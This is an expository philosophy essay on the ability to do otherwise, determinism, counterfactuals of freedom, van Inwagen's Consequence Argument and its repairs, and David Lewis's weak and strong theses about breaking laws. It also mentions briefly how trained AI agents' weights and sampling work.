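# The ability to do otherwise and what makes counterfactuals of freedom true, for people and for trained agents

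## Being able to do otherwise: what is in dispute

People usually assume that someone who acts freely could have acted differently. Philosophers call this power the ability to do otherwise. They disagree about what it is, and about whether anyone would have it if earlier events and the laws of nature fixed every choice. Much of the interest in the question comes from its bearing on praise and blame, since it seems unfair to blame a person for doing the only thing she could do.

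A contractor offers an official money to approve a building permit. The official knows that taking it is wrong, thinks for a minute, and takes it. Nobody threatened her, and she has turned down bribes before. Most people would say that she could have refused, but this could mean several things. It may mean that she is the kind of person who is capable of refusing, that nothing stopped her at that moment, or that she would have refused if she had wanted to. It may also mean something stronger, that when she chose, taking the money and refusing it were both possible continuations of exactly the same past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes this last idea as a garden of forking paths, with more than one future branching off from a single past.

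### Determinism

Determinism seems to rule out alternative futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives the standard definition of determinism, which is that a complete description of the world at any time, together with a complete specification of the laws of nature, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. The entailment is logical, so if the first description and the laws are true, the second description cannot be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* uses P for a description of the whole universe as it was 100 million years ago and L for the conjunction of all the laws. If determinism is true, P and L together entail a unique future, in which the official takes the money.

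The philosopher David Lewis used a somewhat stronger definition in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. On his definition, a world is deterministic if any two worlds that obey its laws and are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at every time. Both definitions allow only one future for a given past and given laws.

A world can be indeterministic because its laws are probabilistic, or because some things in it, such as human choices, fall outside the laws. Whether our world is deterministic is an empirical question that physicists have not settled. The Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory is indeterministic, while the many-worlds interpretation is deterministic. It is also possible that particles behave randomly but large objects, including people, still follow deterministic laws, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls near determinism.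 So randomness among particles would not by itself show that the official had two futures open to her.

Determinism is distinct from predictability, though the two are easily confused, and Karl Popper, following Pierre-Simon Laplace, defined determinism in terms of predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives reasons for distinguishing them. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state lead to large differences later, so a finite observer may be unable to predict even a small part of a deterministic world for a short time. Mathematical work also suggests that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict its whole future. Conversely, a colleague who knows the official well might predict correctly that she will take the money, but we would learn very little from this about whether determinism is true.

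Determinism also differs from the thesis that every event has a cause, though older writers often treated the two as equivalent. Most philosophers of causation now accept that a cause can raise the probability of its effect without guaranteeing it. The size of the bribe might cause the official to take it even if everything up to that point had left some chance that she would refuse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still defines determinism, roughly, as the thesis that every event is completely caused by prior events. That is close to the standard definition only if "completely" means that the causes leave no other outcome possible.

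Finally, determinism says more than that there are truths about the future. Suppose it was already true on Monday that the official would take the money on Friday. Almost all philosophers reject the fatalist's conclusion that she had to take it, because a proposition can be true without being necessary or unavoidable. If she had refused on Friday, it would have been true on Monday that she was going to refuse. If determinism is true, the state of the world on Monday and the laws of nature together entailed that she would take the money. Whether this removes her ability to refuse has to be settled by a separate argument.

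### The main positions

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true, or even that people are free. Incompatibilists who think that people act freely, and therefore that determinism is false, are called libertarians (unrelated to the political position). Those who think that determinism is true, and therefore that people lack free will, are called hard determinists.

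Free-will scepticism is the broader view that nobody has free will. Some sceptics are hard determinists. Others, such as Galen Strawson, argue that free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true. The philosopher Gregg Caruso, interviewed in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll, 2026), denies that free will exists but still favours making good choices, and has a new book on how to live well without it.

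The latest figures on how philosophers divide on free will come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers. PhilPeople's *Free will* reports the answers of 1,758 respondents, counting everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view. It also compares the 2009 answers with 2020 answers from a similar set of leading departments.

| View | 2020, all respondents | 2009, leading departments | 2020, similar departments |
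|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.16% | 59.08% | 62.81% |
| Libertarianism | 18.83% | 13.75% | 12.81% |
| No free will | 11.21% | 12.24% | 10.03% |

Compatibilism is well ahead in every column, and its lead grew slightly in the departments that can be compared over time. Only about 23 percent of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey, so small differences are weak evidence. Philosophers who chose the same answer may also have meant different things by it. "No free will" covers both hard determinists and people who think free will is impossible in any world, and many recent writers use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility instead of free will.

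Compatibilists also differ over where the incompatibilist goes wrong. Some hold that the official could have refused even if determinism is true. Others are willing to concede that she could not, and argue that freedom or responsibility does not require that ability. Both groups also face a worry about sourcehood, which is being the origin of one's action in the way responsibility requires. If conditions in place before the official was born were sufficient for her taking the money, it is hard to see her as the ultimate source of what she did, whether or not she had alternatives.

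### Ability and responsibility

Some of the apparent disagreement about the official goes away once we separate two senses of "able". *Abilities* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates them with two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and the other is miles from any court and has no equipment. Both have the general ability to serve, a competence that a person keeps while asleep or tied up. Only the player on the court also has the specific ability to serve here and now, because she has the competence and the opportunity and nothing is in the way.

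The official has the general ability to refuse bribes, since she has done it before, and determinism gives no reason to doubt this. If the contractor had drugged her, she would have kept the general ability but lost the specific one. The dispute is about whether she had the specific ability in the actual case, where nobody drugged her, and it depends on what counts as an obstacle. Many compatibilists would look for obstacles such as threats, drugs and compulsions, and find none. An incompatibilist says that if determinism is true, the past together with the laws of nature is a further obstacle, and that to overcome it the official would need control over events before her birth or over the laws themselves.

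An ability can also be too weak to matter. Alfred Mele points out that in one sense people are able to do whatever they do. For example, someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. He distinguishes this simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. A libertarian presumably wants the official to have had more than a simple ability to refuse. If her refusing would have been like the die landing on six, refusal was possible, but it is doubtful that it was up to her.

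Moral responsibility is closely connected to free will but distinct from it. A falling branch can be causally responsible for a broken car window, but nobody thinks the branch deserves blame. A person is morally responsible for something if it would be appropriate to praise or blame her for it, whether or not anyone does. Most philosophers think this requires free will, and many have accepted the principle of alternative possibilities, that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer thinks instead that responsibility needs a weaker kind of control than free will does, and that determinism would rule out only the stronger kind. One can also consistently hold that people have free will but are never morally responsible, for reasons to do with what blame is. So an argument that the official could not have refused needs a further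 premise to show that nobody should blame her.

### What she could have done and what she would have done

Besides asking whether the official could have refused, we can ask what she would have done in other circumstances. Perhaps she would have refused if the sum had been smaller. That claim is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would have happened if things had been different. We write "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" as A > C.

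The most popular account of such conditionals among philosophers goes back to work by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis in the late 1960s and early 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains it, some possible worlds are closer to the actual world than others, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity. The simplest version of the rule is:

A > C is true if and only if C is true in all the closest worlds in which A is true.

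This version assumes there are always closest worlds. Lewis's more general rule also covers the case where worlds get closer and closer without end. Under that rule, A > C is true if some world where A and C are both true is closer than any world where A is true and C is false. A > C also counts as true automatically if there is no possible world of the relevant kind where A is true.

The claim that the official would have refused a smaller sum is true if she refuses it in all the closest possible worlds where the contractor offers less. In these worlds, everything else stays as nearly as possible the same, including her character and her debts. Worlds in which she underwent a religious conversion that morning are too remote to count.

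Adding detail to the "if" clause can reverse the answer. It may be true that she would have refused a smaller sum, and also true that she would have accepted a smaller sum if her rent had been overdue. Both can be true because her rent is paid in the closest worlds where she is offered a smaller sum, and the worlds where it is overdue are further away. Some philosophers reject this explanation and hold that a counterfactual covers every relevant world in which the "if" clause is true, and that mentioning the rent changes which worlds are relevant. Their view has recently regained support. On either account, the answer depends on which background facts one holds fixed.

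"Might" makes a weaker claim than "would". On Lewis's account, the official might have refused a smaller sum if she refuses in at least some of the closest worlds. Saying that she might have refused is then equivalent to denying that she would not have refused, though other philosophers dispute this equivalence. Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. If someone had flipped it, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails. Worlds of both sorts seem equally close, and if they are, then on Lewis's account "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker's version does not allow ties, because it selects a single closest world for each "if" clause.

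A counterfactual of freedom is a conditional saying what a particular agent would freely do in a fully specified situation, since any detail left out might change the answer, as with the rent. "If the sum had been smaller" gives only part of the situation. A full specification would include the official's debts, her mood and everything else up to the moment of choice. Despite the name, the situation may actually occur. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century theologian, held that God knows all the true conditionals of this kind before deciding what to create, and his followers call this middle knowledge.

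"She could have refused" and "she would have refused if the sum had been smaller" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. An official so overwhelmed by the actual sum that she was unable to turn it down might still have refused half of it. Another might have been able to refuse and yet have taken the money whatever the sum. Determinism causes no difficulty for the claim about the smaller sum, since that claim concerns worlds in which the contractor offered less. But determinism does seem to threaten the claim that she could have refused, because that claim is about the offer she actually received, with the history she actually had.

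Libertarians have difficulty with the other claim instead. If the official's choice was undetermined, the same past and the same laws allowed her to take the money or refuse it, so it is easy to explain how she could have refused. But if the contractor had never made the offer, it would be unclear what could make it true that she would have taken the money if he had, and not merely that she might have.

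Similar questions arise about trained agents, artificial systems whose dispositions to act come from adjusting many numbers, called weights. In training, a program runs the system on data or rewards its results, and repeatedly changes the weights to make the desired outputs more probable. A trained language model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a further step, often a random draw, selects one.

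## The argument that determinism leaves no one able to do otherwise

The best-known argument that determinism would remove the ability to do otherwise is the Consequence Argument. Carl Ginet, David Wiggins and others developed versions of it in the 1960s and 1970s, but most of the later debate concerns Peter van Inwagen's versions. Informally, the argument is that if determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So the consequences of these things, including our own acts, are not up to us either.

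If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entailed that the official would take the money, and she had no control over either. It seems to follow that she had no control over whether she took it, even though nobody threatened or drugged her. This inference relies on the idea that if we have no control over some facts, we have no control over what follows from them. In the formal versions of the argument, that idea is precise enough to test.

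### The judge who does not raise his hand

Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagines a judge, J, who could stop an execution by raising his right hand at time T, the sign for granting clemency in his country. J deliberates calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies. Nobody has tied J up, drugged him, hypnotised him or put pressure on him, so the usual reasons for saying that someone could not have acted differently are absent.

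Let P₀ be a proposition that gives the complete state of the world at some moment before J's birth, P a proposition that gives its complete state at T, and L the conjunction of all the laws of physics. Van Inwagen requires that a description of the world's state at one time not logically imply, by itself, anything about its state at other times, since otherwise determinism would be trivially true. He also requires that any observable difference, such as whether a hand is raised, be a difference in the state.

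He also introduces the phrase "could have rendered false". Someone who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have rendered false the proposition that he did not reach Chicago by midnight. The argument then has six premises and a conclusion:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If J had raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. If (2) is true and J could have raised his hand at T, then he could have rendered P false.
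4. If J could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, then J could have rendered false the conjunction of P₀ and L.
5. If J could have rendered that conjunction false, he could have rendered L false.
6. J could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, J could not have raised his hand at T.

The first premise is part of the definition of determinism. The second and third hold because a world in which J's hand is up at T is in a different state at T from the actual world. The fourth holds because, if a proposition entails P, anything sufficient to make P false is also sufficient to make that proposition false.

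Van Inwagen supports the fifth premise with the conjunction "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588, and Peter van Inwagen never visits Alaska". He can make this false only if he can visit Alaska, because it is too late to do anything about the Armada. Similarly, J can make the conjunction of P₀ and L false only if J can make L false.

The sixth premise rests on van Inwagen's claim that if anyone can render a proposition false, even by raising a hand, that proposition is not a law of physics. He supports this with an example. Suppose that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist called Jones could build an accelerator that would send protons at twice the speed of light, and never does because it would cost too much. It is then true that nothing ever travels faster than light, but it is not a law, since Jones could have run an experiment that falsified it. Van Inwagen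 excludes from "laws of physics" any laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents, and allows that a determinism based on laws of that kind might be compatible with free will.

Van Inwagen later built the fixed past into his definition of "can render false". Fischer points out in *van Inwagen on Free Will* that this makes the fifth premise trivially true and leaves the sixth as the controversial one. Lewis's well-known reply targets the sixth premise by distinguishing being able to break a law from being able to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken.

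### The version with the operator N

In his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen also gave a version that does without the phrase "render false". It uses an operator N:

Np means: p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p.

As usual in logic, □p means that p is necessary, and p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. The argument needs two rules of inference.

- **Rule alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
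- **Rule beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is the rule that no one has a choice about necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic. Van Inwagen illustrated beta with the example of an exploding sun. If no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes in the year 2000, and no one has a choice about whether all life on earth ends that year if the sun explodes then, then no one has a choice about whether all life on earth ends in 2000.

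Let H be a complete description of the state of the world at some time before people existed, L the conjunction of the laws of nature, and P any truth, for example that the official takes the money.

| Step | Claim | What licenses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H & L) → P) | Definition of determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | Step 1, by ordinary logic |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | Step 2, by alpha |
| 4 | NH | Premise: no one has a choice about the remote past |
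| 5 | N(L → P) | Steps 3 and 4, by beta |
| 6 | NL | Premise: no one has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | NP | Steps 5 and 6, by beta |

Since P can be any truth, it would follow that no one in a deterministic world has ever had a choice about anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this derivation with a well-known fallacy. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true that it will rain, it does not follow that rain tomorrow is necessary. Van Inwagen avoids this mistake. He claims that having no choice is enough like necessity to carry over from premises to conclusion. He does not conclude that it was logically necessary for the official to take the money, and he can allow that the past and the laws could have been different.

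Some compatibilists replied early on that beta must be invalid. If being able to do something just means that one would do it if one tried, the two premises about the past and the laws are true and the conclusion is false. Incompatibilists answered that beta was more plausible than any such analysis of ability. But beta's plausibility comes mostly from examples, and *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) objects that the examples which do not beg the question do not support the rule the argument needs. This objection seems to apply to the exploding sun example. Everyone agrees that nobody can do anything about the sun, so the example is little evidence that the rule holds when the conclusion is about what someone deliberately did.

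### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with beta that does not depend on any compatibilist account of ability. They first showed that alpha and beta yield a rule called agglomeration, which permits inferring N(p & q) from Np and Nq. The proof starts from the logical truth p → (q → (p & q)). By alpha, no one has a choice about it. Given Np, beta yields N(q → (p & q)), and given Nq, a second use of beta yields N(p & q).

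They then gave a counterexample to agglomeration. Suppose that a woman could have tossed a fair coin but didn't. Let p be the proposition that the coin does not land heads, and q the proposition that it does not land tails. Both are true because the coin was never tossed. No one has a choice about p or about q, since no one can make a fair coin land heads or make it land tails. But the woman did have a choice about whether p and q were both true, because she could have tossed the coin, and it would then have landed heads or tails, making p or q false. So agglomeration fails, which means that beta is invalid if alpha is sound. Van Inwagen conceded this in 2000.

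According to *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022), the counterexample succeeds only on one interpretation of "no choice about", and only if we reject conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either A > C or A > not-C is true. Stalnaker's theory includes this principle, so it implies that if the woman had tossed the coin, either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails. If it would have landed heads, she could have done something such that p would have been false, and we can no longer say that no one had a choice about p. This rescues beta, but it also implies that she had a choice about how a fair coin lands, which she could not control. Most defenders of the argument have preferred to change the rule or the meaning of N.

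### Two repairs

Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept the original meaning of N and replaced beta with a more cautious rule. Lampert and Waldrop (2026), in *Free Will and Intensional Operators*, call it Closure:

From Np and □(p → q), infer Nq.

The argument now needs only one premise about the past and the laws, N(H & L). Determinism implies □((H & L) → P), and NP follows by Closure in one step. The coin case doesn't threaten this version, because Closure doesn't let us infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq.

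For the same reason, we cannot derive N(H & L) from NH and NL, so the new premise needs its own defence. Jason Turner explains that Finch and Warfield take having a choice about a truth to mean being able to act in a way that ensures it is false. A compatibilist can then say that the past and the laws are like the two sides of the coin. If the official had refused the bribe in a deterministic world, that would have guaranteed that H and L were not both true, but it would not by itself have guaranteed that H was false, or that L was. So someone who thinks the official was able to refuse can accept both of van Inwagen's original premises and still reject the combined one.

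Finch and Warfield support the combined premise with the principle that no one has a choice about anything made true in the remote past, before there were people to act freely. The principle does not mention determinism, so they are not simply assuming their conclusion. But it applies to the laws of nature only if something in the remote past made them true. Philosophers who think the laws summarize the whole history of the world, including what people do, will deny that anything in the remote past did.

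Van Inwagen's own repair keeps beta but redefines N. He now calls a truth untouchable if no one is, or ever has been, able to do anything such that, if she did it, the proposition might be false. The coin is then no longer a counterexample. If the woman had tossed it, it might have landed heads, so the proposition that it does not land heads is not untouchable.

Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, proves that beta is valid on this definition, using a small and fairly uncontroversial part of the logic of counterfactuals. On Lewis's account of "might", p is untouchable just in case p is true and would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. Suppose that p and p → q are both untouchable, and that a person is able to perform some act. If she performed it, p and p → q would both still be true, and so would q, which follows logically from them. The same holds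 for every person and every act they are able to perform, so q is untouchable too.

Pruss (2013), in *Incompatibilism proved*, reached a similar result for a version of the rule like Finch and Warfield's. Hausmann's proof goes further because it covers beta itself, and therefore agglomeration. If the past and the laws are each untouchable, then so is their conjunction, so the combined premise no longer needs a separate defence.

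The redefinition makes it harder to establish that the past and the laws are untouchable, a question Hausmann leaves open. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody can now affect the remote past. Calling the past untouchable makes the stronger claim that it would have been the same if people had done any of the other things they were able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we can explain why the past seems fixed by the fact that causes come before their effects, but that explanation supports only the weaker claim. If determinism is true and the official had refused, then either the past or the laws would have been different, though her refusal would not have caused the difference.

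The repaired argument is valid, but compatibilists can consistently reject one of its premises. That alone doesn't show that the argument begs the question, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise. But the beliefs about the past and the laws that compatibilists share with incompatibilists are too weak to establish the argument's premises, so incompatibilists have to find further support for those premises.

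### Recent work on the argument

Lampert and Waldrop ask what would make Closure valid whatever exact meaning we give to N. Their answer depends on whether N is intensional. An operator is intensional if replacing the proposition after it with one that is true in exactly the same possible worlds never changes whether the whole sentence is true. "It is necessary that" is intensional, but "Peter believes that" is usually thought not to be, since Peter may believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does.

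They assume that if no one has a choice about a conjunction, no one has a choice about either part of it. Given this, Closure is valid if and only if N is intensional. To see why intensionality is enough, suppose that Np, and that p entails q. Then p is true in exactly the same worlds as p & q. If N is intensional, it follows that N(p & q), and so that Nq.

Closure and alpha also face possible counterexamples. Suppose Nina raises her hand and has a choice about it. She also seems to have a choice about whether she actually raises her hand. But philosophers often use "actually" to refer to the actual world, even when discussing other possible worlds. In this sense, if Nina raises her hand, it is a necessary truth that she actually does. She would then have a choice about a necessary truth, so alpha would fail. Closure would fail too, since every truth entails every necessary truth. *Counterfactuals,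 Counteractuals, and Free Choice* (Lampert and Merlussi 2020) had already used examples with "actually" against the rule.

Another proposed counterexample involves someone in a deterministic world who is able to learn the full truth about the past and the laws but never does, although determinism makes it impossible for her to do so. This example is less useful in this debate because, as Lampert and Waldrop note, an incompatibilist would deny that she has this ability.

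Lampert and Waldrop tentatively conclude that Closure is invalid, though they grant that there is a strong theoretical case for its validity. Even if they are right, their conclusion doesn't defeat van Inwagen's redefined version of the argument. He defines "untouchable" using only ability and counterfactuals, which makes it intensional on the standard theories of counterfactuals. It is untouchable that Nina actually raises her hand, even if she has a choice about it in some ordinary sense. But this version again requires the premises about the past and the laws to be true in the stronger sense.

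Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, gives a version of the argument that needs no special rule for N. He calls a possible world a might-world if someone is able to do something such that, if she did it, that world might be actual. He assumes that every might-world has the same laws as the actual world and is, at some time, in exactly the same state as the actual world. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so no one is able to do anything that would result in a different world being actual.

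Van Inwagen supports the second assumption with a remark by Carl Ginet, "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." He postpones defending the assumption about laws. Suppose that the past and the laws entail that Tim will drink three martinis at a reception tonight, and that a compatibilist says he is able to stop at two. Van Inwagen says the compatibilist must then accept that Tim is able to do something he will not do unless an event that is now causally impossible happens first. He thinks this amounts to a power to work miracles.

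He advises compatibilists to accept this and argue that it is harmless. They could say that the event might be too small for anyone to notice, and that it will never happen, because it is determined that Tim will not use his ability. They could add that a window would break if a brick hit it, even if it is determined that the window will never break. Van Inwagen finds Tim's supposed ability incredible, but he does not think he can refute those who accept it. He describes his aim as setting out the unwelcome consequences of their view. This is a more modest claim than he made in 1975, when he treated the premise about laws as a conceptual truth.

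### The comparison with fatalism

Lampert and Waldrop point out that several other arguments have the same form as Finch and Warfield's version. A fatalist can argue that it was true long ago that the official would take the money, that she has no choice about that past truth, that it entails that she takes the money, and that she therefore has no choice about taking it. Another argument replaces the past truth with an infallible God's past belief that she would take it. In *Snapshot Ockhamism*, Fischer attributes the similarity to a shared premise that some feature of the past is fixed and out of our control.

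If Closure is valid, anyone who rejects the fatalist's conclusion, as almost all philosophers do, must also reject the premise about the past. The natural reason for rejecting it is that there would have been no truth that the official was going to comply if she had refused on Friday. So the incompatibilist has to explain why H differs from that truth, since both are about the past. Van Inwagen's restriction on states gives part of the answer, because H by itself implies nothing about Friday, whereas the truth about what the official was going to do does. But this does not settle whether H would still have been true if she had refused.

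The same form of argument can be used against libertarians. Suppose the official's desires and beliefs caused her to take the money without making it inevitable. One can argue that she had no choice about having those desires and beliefs, or about whether they would lead her to take the money, and therefore that she had no choice about taking it. A libertarian who relies on Closure has to reject one of the premises.

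### A world without a remote past

Joseph Campbell raised a different objection in 2007. Incompatibilism is a claim about every possible deterministic world. The Consequence Argument, however, uses a premise about a time before people existed, and not every deterministic world has such a time. Yamaguchi's *Freedom, responsibility and the past* quotes Campbell's example of a deterministic world where somebody exists at every moment. At the first moment there is Adam, an adult with all the knowledge and powers that moral responsibility requires. He has no remote past before him, so the argument does not show that he was unable to do otherwise.

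Warfield made a related complaint, in a text that Information Philosopher reproduces. Van Inwagen assumes determinism and then adds premises that are true but might have been false. It follows that no one has a choice about anything if our world is deterministic, but not that free will is impossible in every deterministic world.

Anthony Brueckner replied to Campbell that the past need not be remote. No one has a choice at any time about what happened before that time, so the argument applies to everything Adam does after the first moment, but not to his first act. To include that act, Roberto Loss added the principle that the present is fixed too. If I am running now, it is too late for me to do anything about that now. Finch similarly argued that an agent acts freely only if she is able to perform the act at one time and performs it at another.

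Loss's principle allows that people in an indeterministic world have choices about what they will do later, though it may look like fatalism. Its weakness is that it implies Adam is unable to change his first act whether or not his world is deterministic. As Yamaguchi observes, we should then probably not say that determinism makes the act unfree.

Van Inwagen's 2025 version avoids Warfield's complaint if its assumptions are true, because they are necessarily true if true at all. It also implies that Adam could not have acted differently at the first moment. A world with the same deterministic laws in which he acted differently would never be in the same state as his world. But Ginet's remark does not support the assumption in this case, since Adam has no past to add to.

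These objections show that the original argument does not establish incompatibilism about every possible world. They do not apply to the official, whose world existed long before there were people. If no one has a choice about whether H and L are both true, and Closure is valid, determinism still implies that she could not have refused.

Yamaguchi finds that the case of Adam is a bigger problem for a parallel argument about responsibility, in which Np means that p is true and no one is even partly responsible for it. Loss's principle does not carry over to that argument. Even if at the first moment it is too late for Adam to do anything else, it is not obvious that he is not even partly responsible for what he is doing, unless responsibility requires alternatives.

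## Lewis's reply: acting so that a law would have been broken

David Lewis replied to van Inwagen in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). Van Inwagen called it the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism, according to Graham's (2017) review of van Inwagen's book *Thinking about Free Will*.

Lewis was a compatibilist but not a determinist. For the sake of argument, he assumes that people sometimes freely do what the past and the laws determine them to do. In his example, he has just put his hand down on his desk. He did so freely, and he was able to raise it instead. Yet a true proposition H about the state of the world long ago, together with the conjunction L of the laws of nature, implies that he did not raise it.

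### Why L would have been false

If Lewis had raised his hand, a contradiction would have been true, H would have been false, or L would have been false, since H and L together rule out his raising it. Raising his hand would not have made a contradiction true. Lewis also agrees with his opponents that the world long ago would have been just as it was. So L would have been false.

Lewis thinks a law must at least be a regularity without exceptions, so nothing can be both a law and broken. If he had raised his hand, some regularity that is in fact a law would have had an exception, and so would not have been a law.

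His reason for keeping the past fixed comes from his account of which possible worlds are closest to ours. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, sets out the priorities he gave in 1979:

1. It matters most to avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Next, the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly should be as large as possible.
3. After that, it matters to avoid even small, local violations.
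4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all.

Beebee illustrates the trade-off with someone who actually stays at her desk for the next half hour. In two other possible worlds, she arrives at the pub in ten minutes. In the first, she sits at her desk until the last tenth of a second, then vanishes and reappears in the pub doorway. In the second, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she suddenly wants a beer, and she walks to the pub. The first world matches ours for longer, but it requires an enormous violation of our laws, so the second is closer to ours.

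The closest world where Lewis raises his hand is like the second pub world. It matches ours exactly until shortly before he raises it. Then a small event, probably in his brain, breaks our laws, and everything afterwards follows them again. Lewis called such an event a divergence miracle. It is a miracle only relative to our laws, because it does not violate the laws of the world where it happens.

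### Breaking windows, promises and laws

Lewis imagines an opponent who takes him to be claiming the power to break the laws of nature, and who asks whether he can also bend spoons. He answers by distinguishing two theses:

- **Weak thesis:** he is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would be broken.
- **Strong thesis:** he is able to break a law.

Lewis accepts the weak thesis and rejects the strong one. He explains the difference by comparing breaking a law with breaking a window or a promise. If he is able to throw a stone that would shatter a window, he is able to break the window, because his throw would cause a window-breaking event. If he has promised never to throw a stone, he is able to break the promise, because the throw would itself be a promise-breaking event. Lewis thinks a person has broken something only if their act caused a breaking event or was one itself.

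The same test applies to laws. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could cause a law-breaking event. If his hand also moved faster than light during the throw, the throw itself would be a law-breaking event. Lewis agrees that nobody has such abilities.

Raising his hand in the ordinary way meets neither condition. The law-breaking event, or miracle, would have come before he raised his hand, so raising it would not have caused the miracle. If anything, the miracle would have caused his hand to go up. The act also could not have been the miracle itself, because he did not actually raise his hand and could have begun to do so only after events had diverged from their actual course. Lewis adds that no other act of his would have been the miracle or caused it.

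Lewis considers an objection based on his own theory of causation, which explains causation in terms of counterfactuals. If the miracle would have occurred had he raised his hand, and not otherwise, the theory might seem to imply that raising his hand would have caused the earlier miracle. Lewis replies that no particular miracle would definitely have occurred, because the divergence could have happened in various ways. So no particular earlier event depends on the act in the way the theory requires.

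### Which premise fails

Van Inwagen's 1975 argument used the phrase "could have rendered false", which Lewis thinks can be understood in two ways. On his definition, an event would falsify a proposition if and only if, necessarily, the proposition is false if the event occurs. A person could have rendered a proposition false in the weak sense if they were able to do something such that, if they had done it, some event would have falsified the proposition. In the strong sense, that event must be the person's act itself or something the act would have caused.

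He could, in both senses, have rendered the conjunction of H and L false. He raises his hand in no possible world where H and L are both true, so raising it would itself have falsified the conjunction. But it would not have falsified L, because in some possible worlds with a different past he raises his hand and L is true. Van Inwagen's premise 5 was that someone who could have rendered the conjunction false could have rendered L false, and premise 6 was that he could not have rendered L false.

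| Claim | Weak sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis could have rendered H & L false | True | True |
| Lewis could have rendered L false | True | False |
| Premise 5 | True | False |
| Premise 6 | False | True |

Neither sense makes both premises true. Lewis thinks van Inwagen's examples seemed to support them because the two senses give the same result in those cases. Jones's particle accelerator, for example, would cause a law-breaking event, so if Jones could build it, he could render a law false in both senses. This leaves open whether someone could render a law false in the weak sense alone.

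Fischer (1988), in *Freedom and Miracles*, makes the same point with the example of a bureaucrat who tells an engineer to find a way of travelling faster than light. The demand is absurd, but to explain why, we need only the narrow principle that no one can do anything that would be or cause a law-breaking event. That principle does not imply that Lewis was unable to raise his hand. Fischer also thinks the argument is important because it shows that compatibilists like Lewis depend on a fine distinction between two abilities and need to explain why people have only one of them.

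In a footnote, Lewis discusses a third definition that van Inwagen had suggested to him. On this definition, someone could have rendered a proposition false if he could have arranged things in some way, and his doing so, together with the whole truth about the past, implies that the proposition is false. As Fischer pointed out, this definition makes premise 5 trivial. Premise 6 then amounts to the claim that Lewis could not have arranged things in any way that the past and the laws determined him not to. Anyone who thinks people are sometimes able to do what they are determined not to do obviously denies this, so Lewis finds it uninstructive to be told that he must deny it.

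### Could a decision be the miracle?

Beebee thinks Lewis has no good reason to accept the weak thesis while rejecting the strong one. She imagines bidding for a house at auction in a deterministic world. A rival bids slightly more than her limit, and just before the hammer falls she decides not to raise her hand. Lewis should say that she was able to raise it. But the divergence miracle might have been her deciding to raise it. If she was able to make that decision, and making it would have been a law-breaking act, then the strong thesis is true of her.

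Lewis cannot reply that a decision she never actually made would have needed an earlier divergence. The miracle never actually happened either, so by the same reasoning it would need an earlier miracle, and so on without end. So some event that never actually happened has to come first.

His definition of falsifying does not help either. Deciding to bid does not by itself contradict the laws, since she might lawfully have decided to bid if she had been richer, but neither do many divergence miracles. A few neurons firing, for example, contradicts the laws only given the state of the brain at the time. Beebee therefore proposes that an event is law-breaking, relative to our laws, if the event and its circumstances are together inconsistent with those laws but the circumstances alone are not. By this definition, reappearing in the pub doorway is law-breaking and walking through it is not. Deciding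 to bid could also be law-breaking.

One might answer that decisions take time, and that the miracle would be the firing of the first few neurons, which is not yet a decision. This seems right for many decisions, but it does not help with a decision that happens all at once. Lewis allows that in a world of discrete processes, one way of diverging might clearly need a smaller miracle than any other. Beebee needs only one possible world in which the smallest miracle is a decision, because she takes it to be a necessary truth that nobody can break a law of nature.

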